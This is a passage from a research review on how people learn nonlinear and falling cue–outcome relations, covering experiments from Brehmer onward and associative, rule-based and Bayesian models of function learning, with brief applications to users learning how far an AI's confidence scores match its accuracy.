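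Working in pairs may have distorted these results. In the 54-pair experiment, Brehmer found that people paid too much attention to what their partners said and too little to the outcomes. But Sheets and Miller, who tested 80 male undergraduates in 1974, also found that when there were several cues, people did worse with U-shaped and inverted-U relations than with linear ones. They attributed the difference mainly to how well people detected the nonlinear part of the relation, which corresponds to $C$ in the lens model equation.

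Sheets and Miller's participants had trouble discovering the curve, while Brehmer's had trouble applying it consistently. Other experiments suggest that applying a curve consistently is hard even for people who know the rule. When Brehmer tested how well people apply a given rule in 1971, they were less skilled with the U and the inverted U than with the falling line. In 1986, Rothstein trained 80 undergraduates and then put them under time pressure. They became less consistent only when the task included curved relations, and the weights they gave the cues did not change. People who have learned a curve are therefore likely to judge less consistently when they are in a hurry.

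A task may also be harder to learn when it combines two relations of different shapes. Lindberg and Brehmer tested this in 1980 with 36 undergraduates who already knew how the first of two cues was related to the criterion. This knowledge helped them learn the second cue if its relation had the same shape and hindered them if the shape was different. Lindberg and Brehmer concluded that results from single-cue tasks can't simply be applied to tasks with several cues.

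Timothy Earle's experiments provide the strongest evidence that being used to linear relations can keep people from learning nonlinear ones. In 1970 he trained 40 male students for 60 trials each on either a linear or a nonlinear cue, then had them work in pairs on a task in which both cues were equally valid. In half of the pairs, both partners had learned the same cue and rule, while in the other half, one had learned the linear cue and the other the nonlinear one. The mixed pairs adapted significantly better. According to Holzworth's summary, this was because students trained on the linear cue could not learn to use the nonlinear one from the task alone.

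In a later account of this research, Earle reported that people who had learned a nonlinear rule could learn a linear one without help from a partner. In another of the studies, people learned a rising line from the task itself but needed information from a partner before they could use a falling line, a U or an inverted U.

In his 1973 dissertation, Earle tested whether careful reasoning helps people learn an inverted-U relation. Participants had 90 trials with two cues, one worthless and the other related to the criterion by an inverted U. For half of them, the criterion followed this rule exactly, and for the others about a tenth of its variance was noise. Within each half, some worked slowly with numbers, pencil and paper, while others judged quickly from a graphical display. The slow reasoners did better when the rule was exact, but the quick judges did better when there was noise. Careful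 analysis can go wrong with noisy outcomes if people try to explain every deviation.

### Do people ever fail to learn at all?

The strongest claim that people fail to learn nonlinear relations comes from an experiment Brehmer published in 1987. His 32 undergraduates quickly learned multiple-cue tasks with linear relations but did not learn those with nonlinear relations at all. He had the students state their hypotheses on every trial. They were mostly thinking about how to combine the cues and hardly considered what shape each cue's relation might have.

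Hoffman, Earle and Slovic reported a similar failure in 1981, in a study of 182 people who predicted a number from three numerical cues. People did not learn nonlinear relations from being shown the correct answer after each prediction. According to Holzworth, letting them choose the cue values or presenting the values in a systematic order made no difference. But people did learn from other kinds of feedback, so the relations were not too complicated for them to understand.

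Such failures also occur with relations that aren't curved. In a series of experiments from 1973, Schmitt gave participants 150 trials with two cues. When the criterion fell as the cues rose, participants showed little or no sign of learning.

All of these failures occurred in tasks with more than one cue. In single-cue experiments, people improved on J-shaped, U-shaped and quadratic relations, and Byun's participants even learned a sine wave. This fits Brehmer's observation about his students' hypotheses, since people with only one cue can concentrate on the shape of its relation to the outcome without having to work out how to combine cues.

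People can sometimes learn these relations even with several cues, however. In 1980, Mellers had 94 people predict a number from two numerical cues. They learned to predict accurately much sooner when the rule was additive and linear, but their predictions eventually took the right form with other rules too. Summers, Summers and Karkau's students learned exponential and multiplicative relations from two cues over 640 trials, more than four times as many as Schmitt's participants had. Some of the reported failures may therefore have occurred because the experiment ended too soon. In 1972, Deane, Hammond and Summers described earlier results with complex nonlinear tasks as poor performance with slow improvement, which is more accurate for the field as a whole than "not at all".

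Little evidence therefore supports the claim that people never learn a nonlinear relation when there is only one cue, such as a displayed confidence score. A more likely failure, which Sawyer observed, is that people settle for a rising straight line because noise hides the bend. Users who see only whether each answer was right or wrong are especially at risk, because that feedback is very noisy.

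## Why do people start by expecting a rising straight line?

A learner who expects a rising straight line will be slow to learn a falling relation and may never notice a gentle bend in a rising one. Psychologists have three main explanations of how this "positive-linear expectation" works. The first is that people test one rule at a time and usually try the rising line first. The second is that they link individual cue values to outcomes, and start by linking larger values to larger outcomes. The third is that they weigh many possible relations at once and give rising lines the most weight before seeing any outcomes.

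### Testing one rule at a time

In 1974, Brehmer proposed that people have a mental ranking of possible relations. They pick one, predict with it for a while, and pick another if it does badly. The higher a relation ranks, the more likely they are to pick it. According to Holzworth, Brehmer considered four relations (the rising line, the falling line, the inverted U and the U) and tested the idea in five experiments with 108 undergraduates and 32 high school students.

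The first three experiments measured how readily each relation came to mind by asking people to estimate and produce relations. Rising lines came to mind more readily than falling ones, and curves least readily. The fourth experiment compared how fast people learned the four relations, and the speeds fit this ranking. In the fifth, participants reported what they were thinking as they learned, and tried the relations in the predicted order. These experiments are the best evidence for the explanation because Brehmer measured the ranking separately from the learning speeds it was meant to explain.

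In a second study from the same year, Brehmer, Kuylenstierna and Liljergren had 128 high school and university students learn the same four relations with a stronger or a weaker cue. The earlier ranking predicted how often the students named each relation as their hypothesis. The researchers also compared the rule each student stated with the rule that best described the student's predictions. The two matched better for straight lines than for curves, so students could apparently name a curve without being able to predict from it reliably.

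Busemeyer and colleagues describe Brehmer's order in more mathematical terms. In their version, learners fit a formula of the form

$$\hat{y} = b_0 + b_1x + b_2x^2 + b_3x^3$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the prediction. They first try a linear rule, which uses only $b_0$ and $b_1$, then a quadratic one, which adds $b_2$, and finally a cubic one, which adds $b_3$ and can change direction twice. This agrees with the four-relation version as far as the two overlap, since rising and falling lines are both linear and both kinds of U are quadratic.

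Noise makes a wrong rule hard to reject. Without noise, one clear miss shows that a rule is wrong. With noise, even the right rule misses on almost every trial, so a learner has to compare the total errors of different rules. The table shows roughly how many trials it takes before the right rule has a 95 percent chance of a smaller total squared error than the wrong one. It uses the earlier invented relations and bell-shaped noise with a standard deviation of 16 points.

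| True relation | Wrong rule | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| Falling line | Rising line | 2 |
| Inverted-U | Best straight line (flat) | 5 |
| Threshold | Best straight line | 17 |
| Rising but curved | Best straight line | 45 |

These figures assume a learner who knows both rules exactly and remembers every error. People usually need far more than two trials to learn a falling line or five to learn an inverted U. Their main difficulty with these relations must therefore be thinking of the right rule, as Brehmer's ranking implies. Until they think of it, they have nothing to compare the rising line with and can attribute its errors to chance. With a rising curve, they could know the right rule for dozens of trials and still be unable to tell that it fits better than a straight line.

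Busemeyer and colleagues complain that nobody specified how learners search for a rule. Brehmer did not state exactly when a learner gives up a rule, or how the learner chooses the slope and height of the line to test. Suppose a learner choosing among four rules picks the inverted U one time in ten. The learner will need ten picks on average to reach it if rejected rules go back into the pool, but at most four if they stay out. Unless such details are specified, the explanation is compatible with both fast and slow learning.

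People can learn a wave with many ups and downs, but a cubic curve can't follow one. Polynomial curves can also change direction beyond the range of the training examples. Suppose the outcomes at cue values of 10, 30 and 50 are 20, 64 and 80, a rising relation that flattens out. The quadratic curve through these points gives 68 at a cue value of 70, so it has already turned down. When Delosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel trained people on a relation with this shape, they continued it upward.

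### Linking cue values to outcomes

Busemeyer and colleagues instead adapted a network that other researchers had developed to explain how people sort things into categories. Their associative-learning model, or ALM, has no rules about the shape of a relation. It has a row of input nodes, each standing for a cue value, and a row of output nodes, each standing for a possible outcome. Every input node connects to every output node, and the strength of each connection can change. In their simulations, converted here to a scale from 0 to 100, each whole number has an input node.

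Each trial has three steps. The cue first activates the input nodes, most strongly the one that matches it and less strongly its neighbors:

$$a_i = \exp\left[-\left(\frac{X_i - x}{\sigma}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $x$ is the cue, $X_i$ is the value that input node $i$ stands for, and $\sigma$ sets how far the activation spreads. Busemeyer and colleagues set $\sigma$ to the equivalent of 5 points. A cue of 40 therefore produces an activation of 1 at node 40, 0.37 at node 45 and 0.02 at node 50.

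The activation then passes through the connections. Output node $j$ receives

$$o_j = \sum_i w_{ji}\,a_i$$

where $w_{ji}$ is the strength of the connection from input node $i$. The more activation an output node receives compared with the others, the more likely the model is to give its value as the prediction. The average prediction is the mean of all the output values, weighted by their activation.

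Finally, the true outcome activates the output nodes around it in the same bell-shaped pattern, $c_j$, and the connections change to reduce the difference:

$$\text{change in } w_{ji} = \alpha\,a_i\,(c_j - o_j)$$

This is the delta rule, with the learning rate $\alpha$ set to 0.07 in the simulations. Connections from inactive input nodes don't change, so the network mainly learns about cue values close to the one it has just received.

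The positive-linear expectation comes from the connection strengths set before training. Busemeyer and colleagues gave each connection between an input node and the output node with the same value a strength of 1, and all others a strength of 0. The untrained network therefore repeats the cue, following the rule $y = x$.

Suppose the first cue is 40 and the true outcome is 60. The network begins by predicting 40. The delta rule weakens the connections to outputs around 40 and strengthens those to outputs around 60. With the values above, each such trial removes about 44 percent of the remaining error, so the average prediction for this cue rises from 40 to 49, then to 54 and 56. The first trial also raises the prediction for a cue of 45 by about 5 points and for a cue of 50 by about 1, but doesn't change the prediction for a cue of 90.

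Without the $y = x$ start, the network learns falling lines as fast as rising ones. If all connections start at random values around zero, the outputs have no built-in direction, so reversing the order of the output nodes turns a rising task into a falling one without changing any calculations. The proof, which Busemeyer and colleagues call elementary, assumes that both tasks use the same cue values and outcomes.

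A network that starts with $y = x$ makes no errors when its task is to repeat the cue. When the outcome is instead 100 minus the cue, with no noise and cues of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, its average error starts at 48 points. The error falls to 27 after each cue has appeared once and to 15 after each has appeared twice. The falling task therefore takes longer to learn, but the final level of performance is the same, in line with Brehmer's 1973 results. In simulations with the same starting connections, the network also reproduced the gap Naylor and Clark found between rising and falling relations.

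Some of the difficulty of learning bent relations may come from how people generalize between similar cues, whatever they expect at the start. In a simulation of Carroll's experiment, a network with no starting expectation still learned a straight line better than a quadratic curve, with average errors of 0.03 and 0.13 on the experiment's scale. One reason is that each prediction blends what the network has learned about neighboring cues. On a straight line, the neighbors on either side balance out, but at a peak both are lower and pull the prediction down.

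The weakness of this explanation is that the researchers put the expectation in by hand. The network shows what follows from starting with $y = x$ but not why anyone would. Busemeyer and colleagues also had to change the starting connections to match the order in which people found five rising relations difficult in Byun's experiment. They replaced $y = x$ with a proportional rule that matches the lowest cue to the lowest outcome, the highest cue to the highest outcome, and everything between in proportion:

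$$\frac{y - z_{\min}}{z_{\max} - z_{\min}} = \frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}$$

A learner can start this way only if they know the range of outcomes before getting any feedback. A visible response scale might show them that range, but the researchers chose the rule because it fitted the data.

### Continuing a line beyond the examples

The basic network also can't extend what it has learned. Training changes only the connections near the trained cues, so predictions further away follow the starting rule. People extrapolate better. When Delosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel trained people on the middle of the cue range and tested them outside it, the participants' predictions went in the right direction but were less accurate than those for new cues within the range.

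The three researchers solved this by adding a step at the moment of prediction. The result is EXAM, short for extrapolation-association model. For a cue $x$ outside the trained range, it recalls what the network has learned about the nearest trained cue, $X_1$, and the next one, $X_2$, and draws a straight line through the two predictions:

$$\hat{y}(x) = \hat{y}(X_1) + \frac{\hat{y}(X_1) - \hat{y}(X_2)}{X_1 - X_2}\,(x - X_1)$$

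Suppose the trained cues end at 70, and the network has learned to predict 62 for a cue of 60 and 66 for a cue of 70. For a cue of 90, EXAM predicts 66 + 0.4 × 20 = 74, while the network alone falls back to about 90. On an exponential relation, EXAM matched people's extrapolations better than a polynomial formula did. But EXAM is a less simple theory, because it learns by association and answers by applying a straight-line rule.

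Association describes people's learning less well when there are several cues. *Learning in Multiple-cue Judgment Tasks*, by von Helversen and Rieskamp, cites a 2008 comparison by Kelley and Busemeyer between ALM and a network that learns one weight per cue and adds up the results. The network described people's learning better in most tasks, though ALM was the best description for a considerable minority of participants. In von Helversen and Rieskamp's own simulations with five two-valued cues, ALM performed poorly with fewer than 50 training trials and caught up only after 150 or more. Their version of ALM had a separate input node for each of the 32 combinations of cue values, so it needed many trials to encounter them all. This is a smaller problem in single-cue tasks, which have far fewer combinations.

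### Weighing many relations at once

A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for every relation that might be true, called the prior, and updates these probabilities after each outcome. For any two relations, the updating rule is

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\text{probability of the outcome under relation A}}{\text{probability of the outcome under relation B}}$$

Suppose the true relation is a falling line, but a learner initially considers the earlier rising line eight times as likely. The noise has a standard deviation of 16 points. At a cue value of 30, the rising line predicts 35 and the falling line predicts 65. An outcome of 65 is 5.8 times as probable under the falling line, so it reduces the odds in favor of the rising line from 8:1 to about 1.4:1. An equally typical outcome at a cue value of 70 then shifts the odds to 4:1 in favor of the falling line. An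 outcome at a cue value of 50 does not change the odds, because both lines predict 50 there. If the noise is twice as large, it takes about five typical outcomes at 30 or 70 to bring the odds to even.

The prior replaces Brehmer's ranking and is more exact, because it determines how much evidence a learner needs before favoring a different relation. The learner keeps all the relations under consideration and adjusts their probabilities, instead of having to drop one rule and look for another.

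Listing every possible relation would be impractical, so researchers often use Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process doesn't start from a list of shapes. It specifies the outcome the learner expects at each cue value before any feedback and how strongly the outcomes at different cue values should go together. Li, Callaway and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Learn Functions*, use a common formula for the second part, which they call the kernel:

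$$k(x, x') = \sigma_f^2 \exp\left[-\frac{(x - x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right]$$

If two cue values $x$ and $x'$ are close, $k$ is large, so learning the outcome at one changes the prediction at the other. The quantity $\ell$ sets how far this influence reaches, and $\sigma_f$ sets how much the relation can differ from what the learner expected.

For example, suppose a learner expects $y = x$, with $\sigma_f$ and $\ell$ both 20 and a noise standard deviation of 10. The first cue is 40 and the outcome is 60. The learner attributes four fifths of the 20-point difference to the relation and the rest to noise, so its prediction for a cue of 40 rises to 56. Its prediction for 50 rises to 64, and its prediction for 90 hardly changes. This is much like ALM, which also spreads learning to similar cues. But if the learner is certain that the relation is a straight line with a slope of 1 and is unsure only of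 its height, the same outcome raises every prediction by 16 points, including the one for 90.

The same mathematics can describe learning by similarity and learning by rule. In *Modeling human function learning with Gaussian processes*, Griffiths, Lucas and colleagues used this equivalence to connect the two older explanations. In *A rational model of function learning* (2015), Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues developed the idea and compared the errors of several Gaussian process models with people's average errors on 13 relations from earlier experiments. Across all the experiments, the correlation between human and model errors was 0.83 for ALM and ranged from 0.66 to 0.93 for the Gaussian process models. The lowest correlation was for a version that allowed only straight lines.

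The weak point of the Bayesian explanation is its flexibility, because a researcher can choose a prior that fits the results, just as Busemeyer and colleagues chose the starting connections. Lucas and colleagues present their model as an analysis of the problem learners face and its best solution. It doesn't describe the mental steps people go through, and few people could do these calculations in their heads. The explanation therefore needs evidence of people's expectations other than how fast they learn.

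### Passing a relation down a chain

Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky obtained such evidence in 2007 using iterated learning, in which each person learns from the previous person's answers, as in a game of telephone. In each of 50 training trials, a student saw a bar of some width, set the height of a second bar, and then saw the correct height. The student then completed 50 more trials without feedback, and the next student in the chain was trained on those answers as if they were correct. The 288 students formed 32 chains of nine. Eight chains started with a rising line, eight with a falling line, eight with a U-shaped relation and eight with random pairs.

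After nine students, 28 of the 32 chains had arrived at a rising line, three had arrived at a falling line, and one had not settled. All eight chains that started with a falling line kept it for at least one generation, and two still had it at the end. Lucas and colleagues take this as a sign that people also consider falling lines plausible. The U-shaped relation disappeared much more readily.

The reason for running such chains is a mathematical result about Bayesian learners. Suppose every learner has the same prior, correctly understands how the data arise, and chooses each relation with the probability it has after the evidence. If one learner's relation $h$ comes from the prior, the data $d$ passed on have their overall probability under that prior, and the next learner chooses relation $h$ with probability

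$$\sum_d p(h \mid d)\,p(d) = p(h)$$

The prior therefore carries over from one generation to the next. Under fairly general conditions, a long chain of learners ends up at the prior wherever it started, so the final answers show what learners expected before they saw any data.

Real students may not meet those conditions. If they always chose the most probable relation, for example, the outcome would also depend on that habit and on the noise. The 28 chains out of 32 therefore don't mean that people give rising lines a prior probability of 88 percent. The students could also have reached $y = x$ by matching the second bar to the first whenever they were unsure, the same copying that complicates comparisons of rising and falling lines. A chain of ALM networks that start with $y = x$ would also drift toward a rising line. The experiment is strong evidence that people favor rising lines, but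 it doesn't show that they do so by Bayesian reasoning.

### Reading expectations from individual guesses

In *The Human Kernel*, Wilson, Dann and colleagues (2015) tried to work out people's expectations directly. Most earlier researchers had chosen a model and compared it with people's average answers. Wilson and colleagues instead collected individual extrapolations and calculated which kernel would produce them. They chose relations with no simple formula and no noise. In their view, people in noisy experiments tend to fall back on a line with a slope of 1 that starts at zero, which hides what else they can expect.

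In one experiment, 20 people extrapolated a series of irregular curves, the last of which was the same as the first. When they saw that curve again, their extrapolations were more confident and closer to how the curves actually varied. Ten people completed a second series, in which the curves combined complex patterns with linear trends. They seemed increasingly to expect linear trends, and their answers became more alike.

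Forty others continued a sawtooth pattern and a step function, which is a series of flat stretches with abrupt jumps between them. Some produced convincing steps, while standard Gaussian process models, given the same data, did not. So people can expect a threshold when the data suggest one. But the researchers separated the reasonable continuations from the others partly by how long people took and how much their answers varied, so the result shows that some people can do this, not that most do. The participants also saw the data on a graph, whereas someone who sees one outcome at a time has to remember the earlier ones to notice a step.

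### What sets the explanations apart

The order in which people find relations difficult can't settle the matter. When Lucas and colleagues compared human and model errors within each experiment, the average correlation was 0.99 for ALM and also 0.99 for one of their own models. The explanations differ more clearly in other respects:

| | Testing rules | ALM | Bayesian learning |
|---|---|---|---|
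| How one person's predictions change | In jumps, when the rule changes | Gradually, near the cues just seen | As fast as the evidence warrants, possibly at all cue values |
| Effect of the order of training cues | Can change which rule the learner finds | Changes what the network learns | Should disappear once all the data are in |
| Predictions outside the trained range | Follow the current rule | Return to the starting rule | Depend on the prior |

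People learn difficult relations better when the cues come in increasing order, but this does not prove that they test hypotheses. Researchers long took it as evidence of hypothesis testing because a systematic sequence seems ideal for testing a rule. However, Busemeyer and colleagues found the same advantage in ALM. Its average error on a quadratic relation was 0.031 with ordered cues and 0.044 with random ones, and on a falling line the errors were 0.028 and 0.033.

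The effect of cue order could still be a problem for the Bayesian explanation. A Bayesian learner multiplies the probabilities of all the outcomes, so their order doesn't change the result. Ordered cues would still help during training, because each new cue is close to the last one. But if people who trained with ordered cues also did better on a later test with the same cues for everyone, that would show that people don't combine the evidence in this ideal way.

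The way people extrapolate rules out some versions of each explanation but doesn't show which explanation is right. It counts against plain ALM, polynomial rules and a Gaussian process with no overall trend. According to Lucas and colleagues, people trained on a quadratic relation make predictions that fall, on average, between the true curve and a straight line through the nearest examples. This average could result if each person gave some weight to both, or if some people followed the curve and others the line, so individual answers like those Wilson and colleagues collected are more informative.

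Averaging across people can also make sudden learning look gradual. If 20 people each switch abruptly from a rising to a falling rule, but on different trials, their average predictions change smoothly. In a 1974 experiment that Holzworth summarizes, Norman had 40 undergraduates produce movements that combined two earlier ones. He avoided the averaging problem by asking them on every trial which of four rules they thought was correct, and concluded that they learned the form of the rule all at once. However, giving them four rules to choose from may have encouraged them to think in terms of rules.

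Another test is to change the relation during the experiment. *Learning in a changing environment* reports three experiments in which relations between several cues and an outcome changed suddenly or gradually. People adapted to both kinds of change, with no sign that they adapted differently, and they understood well what they had learned. ALM and a Bayesian model that learns one overall relation fitted the first two experiments equally well. The third experiment tested whether people learn locally, so that experience affects only similar cases, or learn about the relation as a whole. Its results gave more support to learning about the whole relation.

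Plain ALM therefore has the most evidence against it, at least as a complete explanation. The other two explanations are compatible. A Bayesian prior can describe what people expect, and hypothesis testing can describe how they consciously look for an alternative when that expectation fails. This would fit Rolison's findings that students learned more about positive cues than they could put into words, but seemed to need deliberate thought to learn about negative cues.

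People can also keep their preference for straight lines by using more than one. In three experiments from 2004, Kalish, Lewandowsky and Kruschke found that people made predictions as if they were using several overlapping straight lines, even when a single curve could explain the data. Someone may learn an inverted U this way as one line for low cue values and another for high ones, without ever thinking of it as a curve.

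### Is a rising line a sensible bet?

The direction of a relation often depends on how people choose to measure things. For example, the distance driven rises with time, while the distance left to drive falls. People tend to design scores so that more means better or more likely, as with exam marks and credit scores. If most of the numbers they encounter work this way, it is reasonable to expect the same of a new one, even if rising relations are no more common than falling ones in the world at large. This argument is plausible, but confirming it would require counting the relations people actually encounter.

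The case for expecting a straight line is stronger. A learner needs only a few examples to estimate a line's slope and height, and a line is often a good approximation to a relation that always rises. Von Helversen and Rieskamp tested this by simulating two environments, one that followed an additive rule and one that followed a multiplicative rule. The linear additive model performed well in both, whether it had 20 training examples or 250.

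When $x$ is an AI's displayed confidence and $y$ is its accuracy, the rule $y = x$ means perfect calibration. A learner who starts from this rule assumes that an AI showing 80% confidence is right 80% of the time. That assumption is likely to hold if the system's designers have checked its scores against its accuracy, but not otherwise.

People can adjust their expectations when those expectations keep proving wrong. Li and colleagues gave 81 people a series of graphs, each showing some points from a different relation, and had them predict a missing point. The ten training relations had the same shapes for everyone but were 50 points higher for one group than for the other. Both groups then saw the same five test graphs without feedback, and the group trained on higher relations still predicted higher values. In all three of the study's experiments, people who had seen different kinds of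 relations made systematically different predictions from the same data. Experience with many relations changed their expectations. Someone who has learned to use only one cue lacks that experience, and has to discover the shape of the cue's relation despite whatever expectation they started with.

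## What helps people learn a relation that falls or bends?

People may predict badly from a bent relation because they don't know its shape, or because they know it but apply it inconsistently, making different predictions from the same cue value. In 1972, Hammond and Summers called knowing the relation "knowledge" and applying it consistently "cognitive control". According to Holzworth, they argued that poor performance often comes from incomplete control rather than incomplete knowledge, and drew their evidence from cue learning, clinical judgment and conflicts between people.

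The lens model equation puts a number on each. Suppose a researcher fits a curve of the right kind, instead of a straight line, to the outcomes and another to a person's predictions. If the curves leave out nothing but noise, the term $C$ disappears and the equation becomes

$$\text{achievement} = G \times R_e \times R_s$$

Here $G$ is knowledge, or how closely the person's curve matches the true one. $R_s$ is control, or how closely the person's predictions follow the person's own curve. The person can't change $R_e$, which is how closely the outcomes follow the true curve.

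In a task without noise, $R_e$ is 1. Someone who consistently applies a partly wrong rule might have a $G$ of 0.6 and an $R_s$ of 1. Someone else might know the inverted U from the earlier examples exactly but make predictions that scatter around it with a standard deviation of 33 points, which gives a $G$ of 1 and an $R_s$ of 0.6. Both have an achievement of 0.6, but a lesson about the shape would help only the first.

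Also in 1972, Deane, Hammond and Summers applied this approach to complex nonlinear tasks in two experiments with 100 undergraduates. Their results supported scoring how well people acquire knowledge separately from how well they apply it.

The inconsistency in people's predictions seems to be random error, rather than the result of a rule the researcher's curve misses or memories of particular earlier outcomes. Brehmer tested these explanations in 1978 with 48 undergraduates. He measured how well their predictions agreed when the same cue values came up again, and this gave nearly the same figure for inconsistency as the scatter around the fitted rule. He also trained people on one part of the cue range and tested them on the other, where they had no earlier outcomes to remember, and they were just as inconsistent there. Brehmer found less random error in more predictable tasks.

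It also affects people who have only one cue. In 1979, Gray had 44 undergraduates learn single-cue relations, some rising and some falling. They were better at finding a rule that would have worked than at applying it consistently.

### Applying a known rule

In a 1971 experiment, Brehmer gave people the rules, and they were still worst at using the U-shaped and inverted-U rules. In 1976, Brehmer and Qvarnström had 64 undergraduates diagnose a fictitious disease. The students knew how much each symptom mattered and the shape of its relation to the disease, but they still followed the nonlinear rules less skillfully.

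One possible reason is that misreading the cue slightly can cause a larger error when the relation bends. In the earlier examples, the rising line and the inverted U cover the same range of outcomes, but the inverted U covers it twice and so has to be steeper. Misreading the cue by 10 points changes the prediction by 7.5 points anywhere on the line, but can change it by about 26 points at either end of the inverted U.

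In 1976, Brehmer and Svensson tested whether applying a curve is a skill that improves with practice, in three experiments with 72 undergraduates. People improved somewhat, but neither the feedback nor the memory of particular values explained why. The following year, Brehmer looked back on a series of such studies and described some warming up but very little real improvement. In 1979 he published five more experiments, with 100 undergraduates. In the last one, practice reduced the random error in people's predictions but left the systematic error unchanged.

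Practice has a limited effect if it makes people more consistent but doesn't correct the curve they apply. Suppose someone applies an inverted U half as tall as the true one, with random scatter of 16 points. In a task without noise, their typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is about 20 points. Halving the scatter reduces the error to about 15 points, and removing all the scatter would still leave an error of 12.5 points.

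### Telling people the shape

The most direct way to correct people's mistaken idea of a curve is to tell them the right one. In 1973, Hammond, Summers and Deane compared three ways of teaching a noisy task to 30 undergraduates. Some saw the true outcome after every trial, some received information about the properties of the task, and some got both. The outcome feedback was unnecessary and made performance worse.

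Seeing the outcomes can make predictions worse for people who already know the rule, because they can learn nothing from the noise but may still react to it. Suppose someone knows the rule exactly but shifts each new prediction by half of their last error. If the noise has a standard deviation of 16 points, their predictions will wander around the rule with a standard deviation of about 9 points, and their average squared error will be a third higher than if they had ignored the outcomes.

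Other experiments fit this explanation. Schmitt, Coyle and King (1976) gave 160 undergraduates different combinations of feedback, and those who saw outcomes were less consistent. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) gave people a decision rule that was right 70 percent of the time. Holzworth reports that people did worse if they had a cash incentive or the experimenters encouraged them to beat the rule, and that they changed strategy more often after a wrong answer. People did better when the experimenters warned them against abandoning the rule.

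Information about shape can help people learn even relations that they hardly ever discover on their own. In 1976, Steinmann gave 24 undergraduates three tasks with several cues. In one, all three cues had an inverted-U relation to the criterion, and another combined a falling line, an inverted U and a U. The students performed very well on all three tasks, and statistics on their own judgments did not improve their performance further. Steinmann had no group that learned from outcomes alone, so the size of the benefit from shape information is unknown, but Brehmer's students in 1987 learned nothing from outcomes in nonlinear tasks with several cues.

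People can also learn the shape of a relation from someone who already knows it. In 1978, Andersson and Brehmer had some people learn a task from a partner who already knew it and others learn alone from outcomes. Having a partner made little difference when the task was linear but a large difference when it was nonlinear. But learners took longer to approach their teacher's level on the nonlinear task, as one would expect if they understood the curve before they could use it well.

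To help, the information has to be specific. In several experiments, Brehmer and Kuylenstierna told people that the relation was noisy and that they should treat it statistically, but this did not improve their predictions. When the researchers told 32 undergraduates how large an error to expect from the best strategy, the students did worse than those who weren't told. Alm had people practice producing unusual rules before they started learning, and this had no effect either. People also didn't learn falling lines or J-shaped relations better when they had more time to think after each outcome.

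Suggesting the right curve, such as an inverted U, isn't enough, because learners could still test it inaccurately and wrongly reject it. Brehmer asked 18 high school students to test particular rules against the outcomes, and they tested nonlinear rules less accurately than linear ones. They also used the same amount of evidence for weak cues as for strong ones, although weak cues require more.

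A cue's label can also suggest the direction of a relation. Busemeyer and colleagues report that people generally do best when the label suggests the true direction and worst when it suggests the opposite, though they gradually correct for a misleading label. In a 1975 experiment by Muchinsky and Dudycha, students did better with positive cues than negative ones when the cues had abstract names, but about equally well with both when predicting a credit score from debts and creditors. Sniezek's 1986 single-cue experiment is a partial exception, because even misleading labels left people with more knowledge of the task than abstract labels did. The word "confidence" suggests a rising relation, so it would help users learn a rising curve but would not help them notice where a curve falls.

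### Choosing and ordering the cases

The choice of cases can make a relation easier to discover without anyone explaining it. In Slovic's 1974 experiment with 54 undergraduates, a falling line became much easier to learn when he removed the middle cue values, which went with middling outcomes and so fit a rising line just as well as a falling one. In Naylor and Domine's 1981 experiments, people also tended to learn fastest when most cue values lay in two separate clusters, and slowest when most lay near the middle.

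This remedy would mislead learners if the relation were an inverted U. In the earlier example, cue values of 10 and 90 both have an average outcome of 20, so a learner who saw only the extremes would conclude that the cue made no difference. Learners need to see cases from the whole range to find a bend.

The order of the cases can also matter. Byun and Delosh each trained people on the same cue values in either increasing or random order. According to Busemeyer and colleagues, order made no difference with a rising line, but people did slightly better with increasing order when the relation was quadratic or cyclic. In increasing order, the outcomes of the invented inverted U are 20, 65, 80, 65 and 20, so the learner sees them rise and then fall without having to remember scattered trials and sort them.

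Noise should weaken this advantage. If each outcome varies around its average with a standard deviation of 16 points, the difference between two successive outcomes has a standard deviation of about 23. A step of 45 points will usually still be visible, but a step of 15 often won't be. With cue values only 5 points apart, even the steepest steps on this curve are about 14 points, so the learner would have to average many outcomes to see the pattern.

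A sequence can't keep several cues in order unless they rise and fall together. This may be why Hoffman, Earle and Slovic found no benefit from systematic order in their three-cue task. Hagafors avoided this problem in 1983 by letting people see an ordered array of the cue values. People who saw the array found the correct rule more often and learned better than those who didn't, although he tested only 16 people.

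### Records, averages and simpler tasks

People who learn from one case at a time must rely on memory to compare cases. Soyer and Hogarth (2015), in *Learning from experience in nonlinear environments*, tested how much this matters. Participants estimated the probability of succeeding in a competition, which required combining information nonlinearly. The feedback was immediate and accurate. Some participants learned whether they had won, how they had ranked, or both, while others learned the correct probability.

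The chance of winning a competition falls nonlinearly as the number of rivals grows. Suppose a contestant scores higher than 80 percent of possible rivals. The chance of beating all $n$ rivals in a competition is then $0.8^n$.

| Number of rivals | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 80% | 64% | 33% | 11% |
| Average number of rivals who score higher | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 2 |

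Soyer and Hogarth found no evidence that people learned from the results of the competitions. People who saw the correct probabilities learned a little, and a group that also had a memory aid did substantially better. When the researchers restructured the task so that the information combined linearly, people learned to estimate more accurately. In the invented example, asking how many rivals will score higher would make the task linear, because each additional rival adds 0.2 to the answer.

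These experiments test how people combine several pieces of information, so they are only indirect evidence about how people learn the shape of the relation between a single cue and an outcome. They are still relevant because a single win or loss, like a single right or wrong answer from an AI, reveals little about the underlying probability.

When the relations are simple, showing people the correct probabilities can help them much more than showing them the correct weights. In 1992, Tape, Kripal and Wigton taught 60 medical students to predict the risk of cardiovascular death from five risk factors. Students who saw the correct probability for each of 173 simulated cases improved markedly. Those who instead saw the correct weights for the risk factors alongside their own did no better than students without feedback. The researchers suggested that information about the relations is more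 useful when the relations are complex and people don't know how to combine the cues.

People can also simplify a single bent relation. If they know that the invented inverted U peaks at a cue value of 50, they can use the distance from 50 as the cue. The average outcome is then 80 at a distance of 0, 65 at 20 and 20 at 40. This relation still falls and bends, but it no longer changes direction. However, somebody has to find the peak first.

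A record of noisy outcomes helps less than a record of correct probabilities. In 1981, Kuylenstierna and Brehmer gave memory aids and instructions about noise to high school students learning a linear relation with a single cue. Both helped somewhat, but the students didn't realize that a straight line was the best rule and tried more complicated rules to account for random ups and downs. People looking for a bend in a short record could also easily mistake noise for one.

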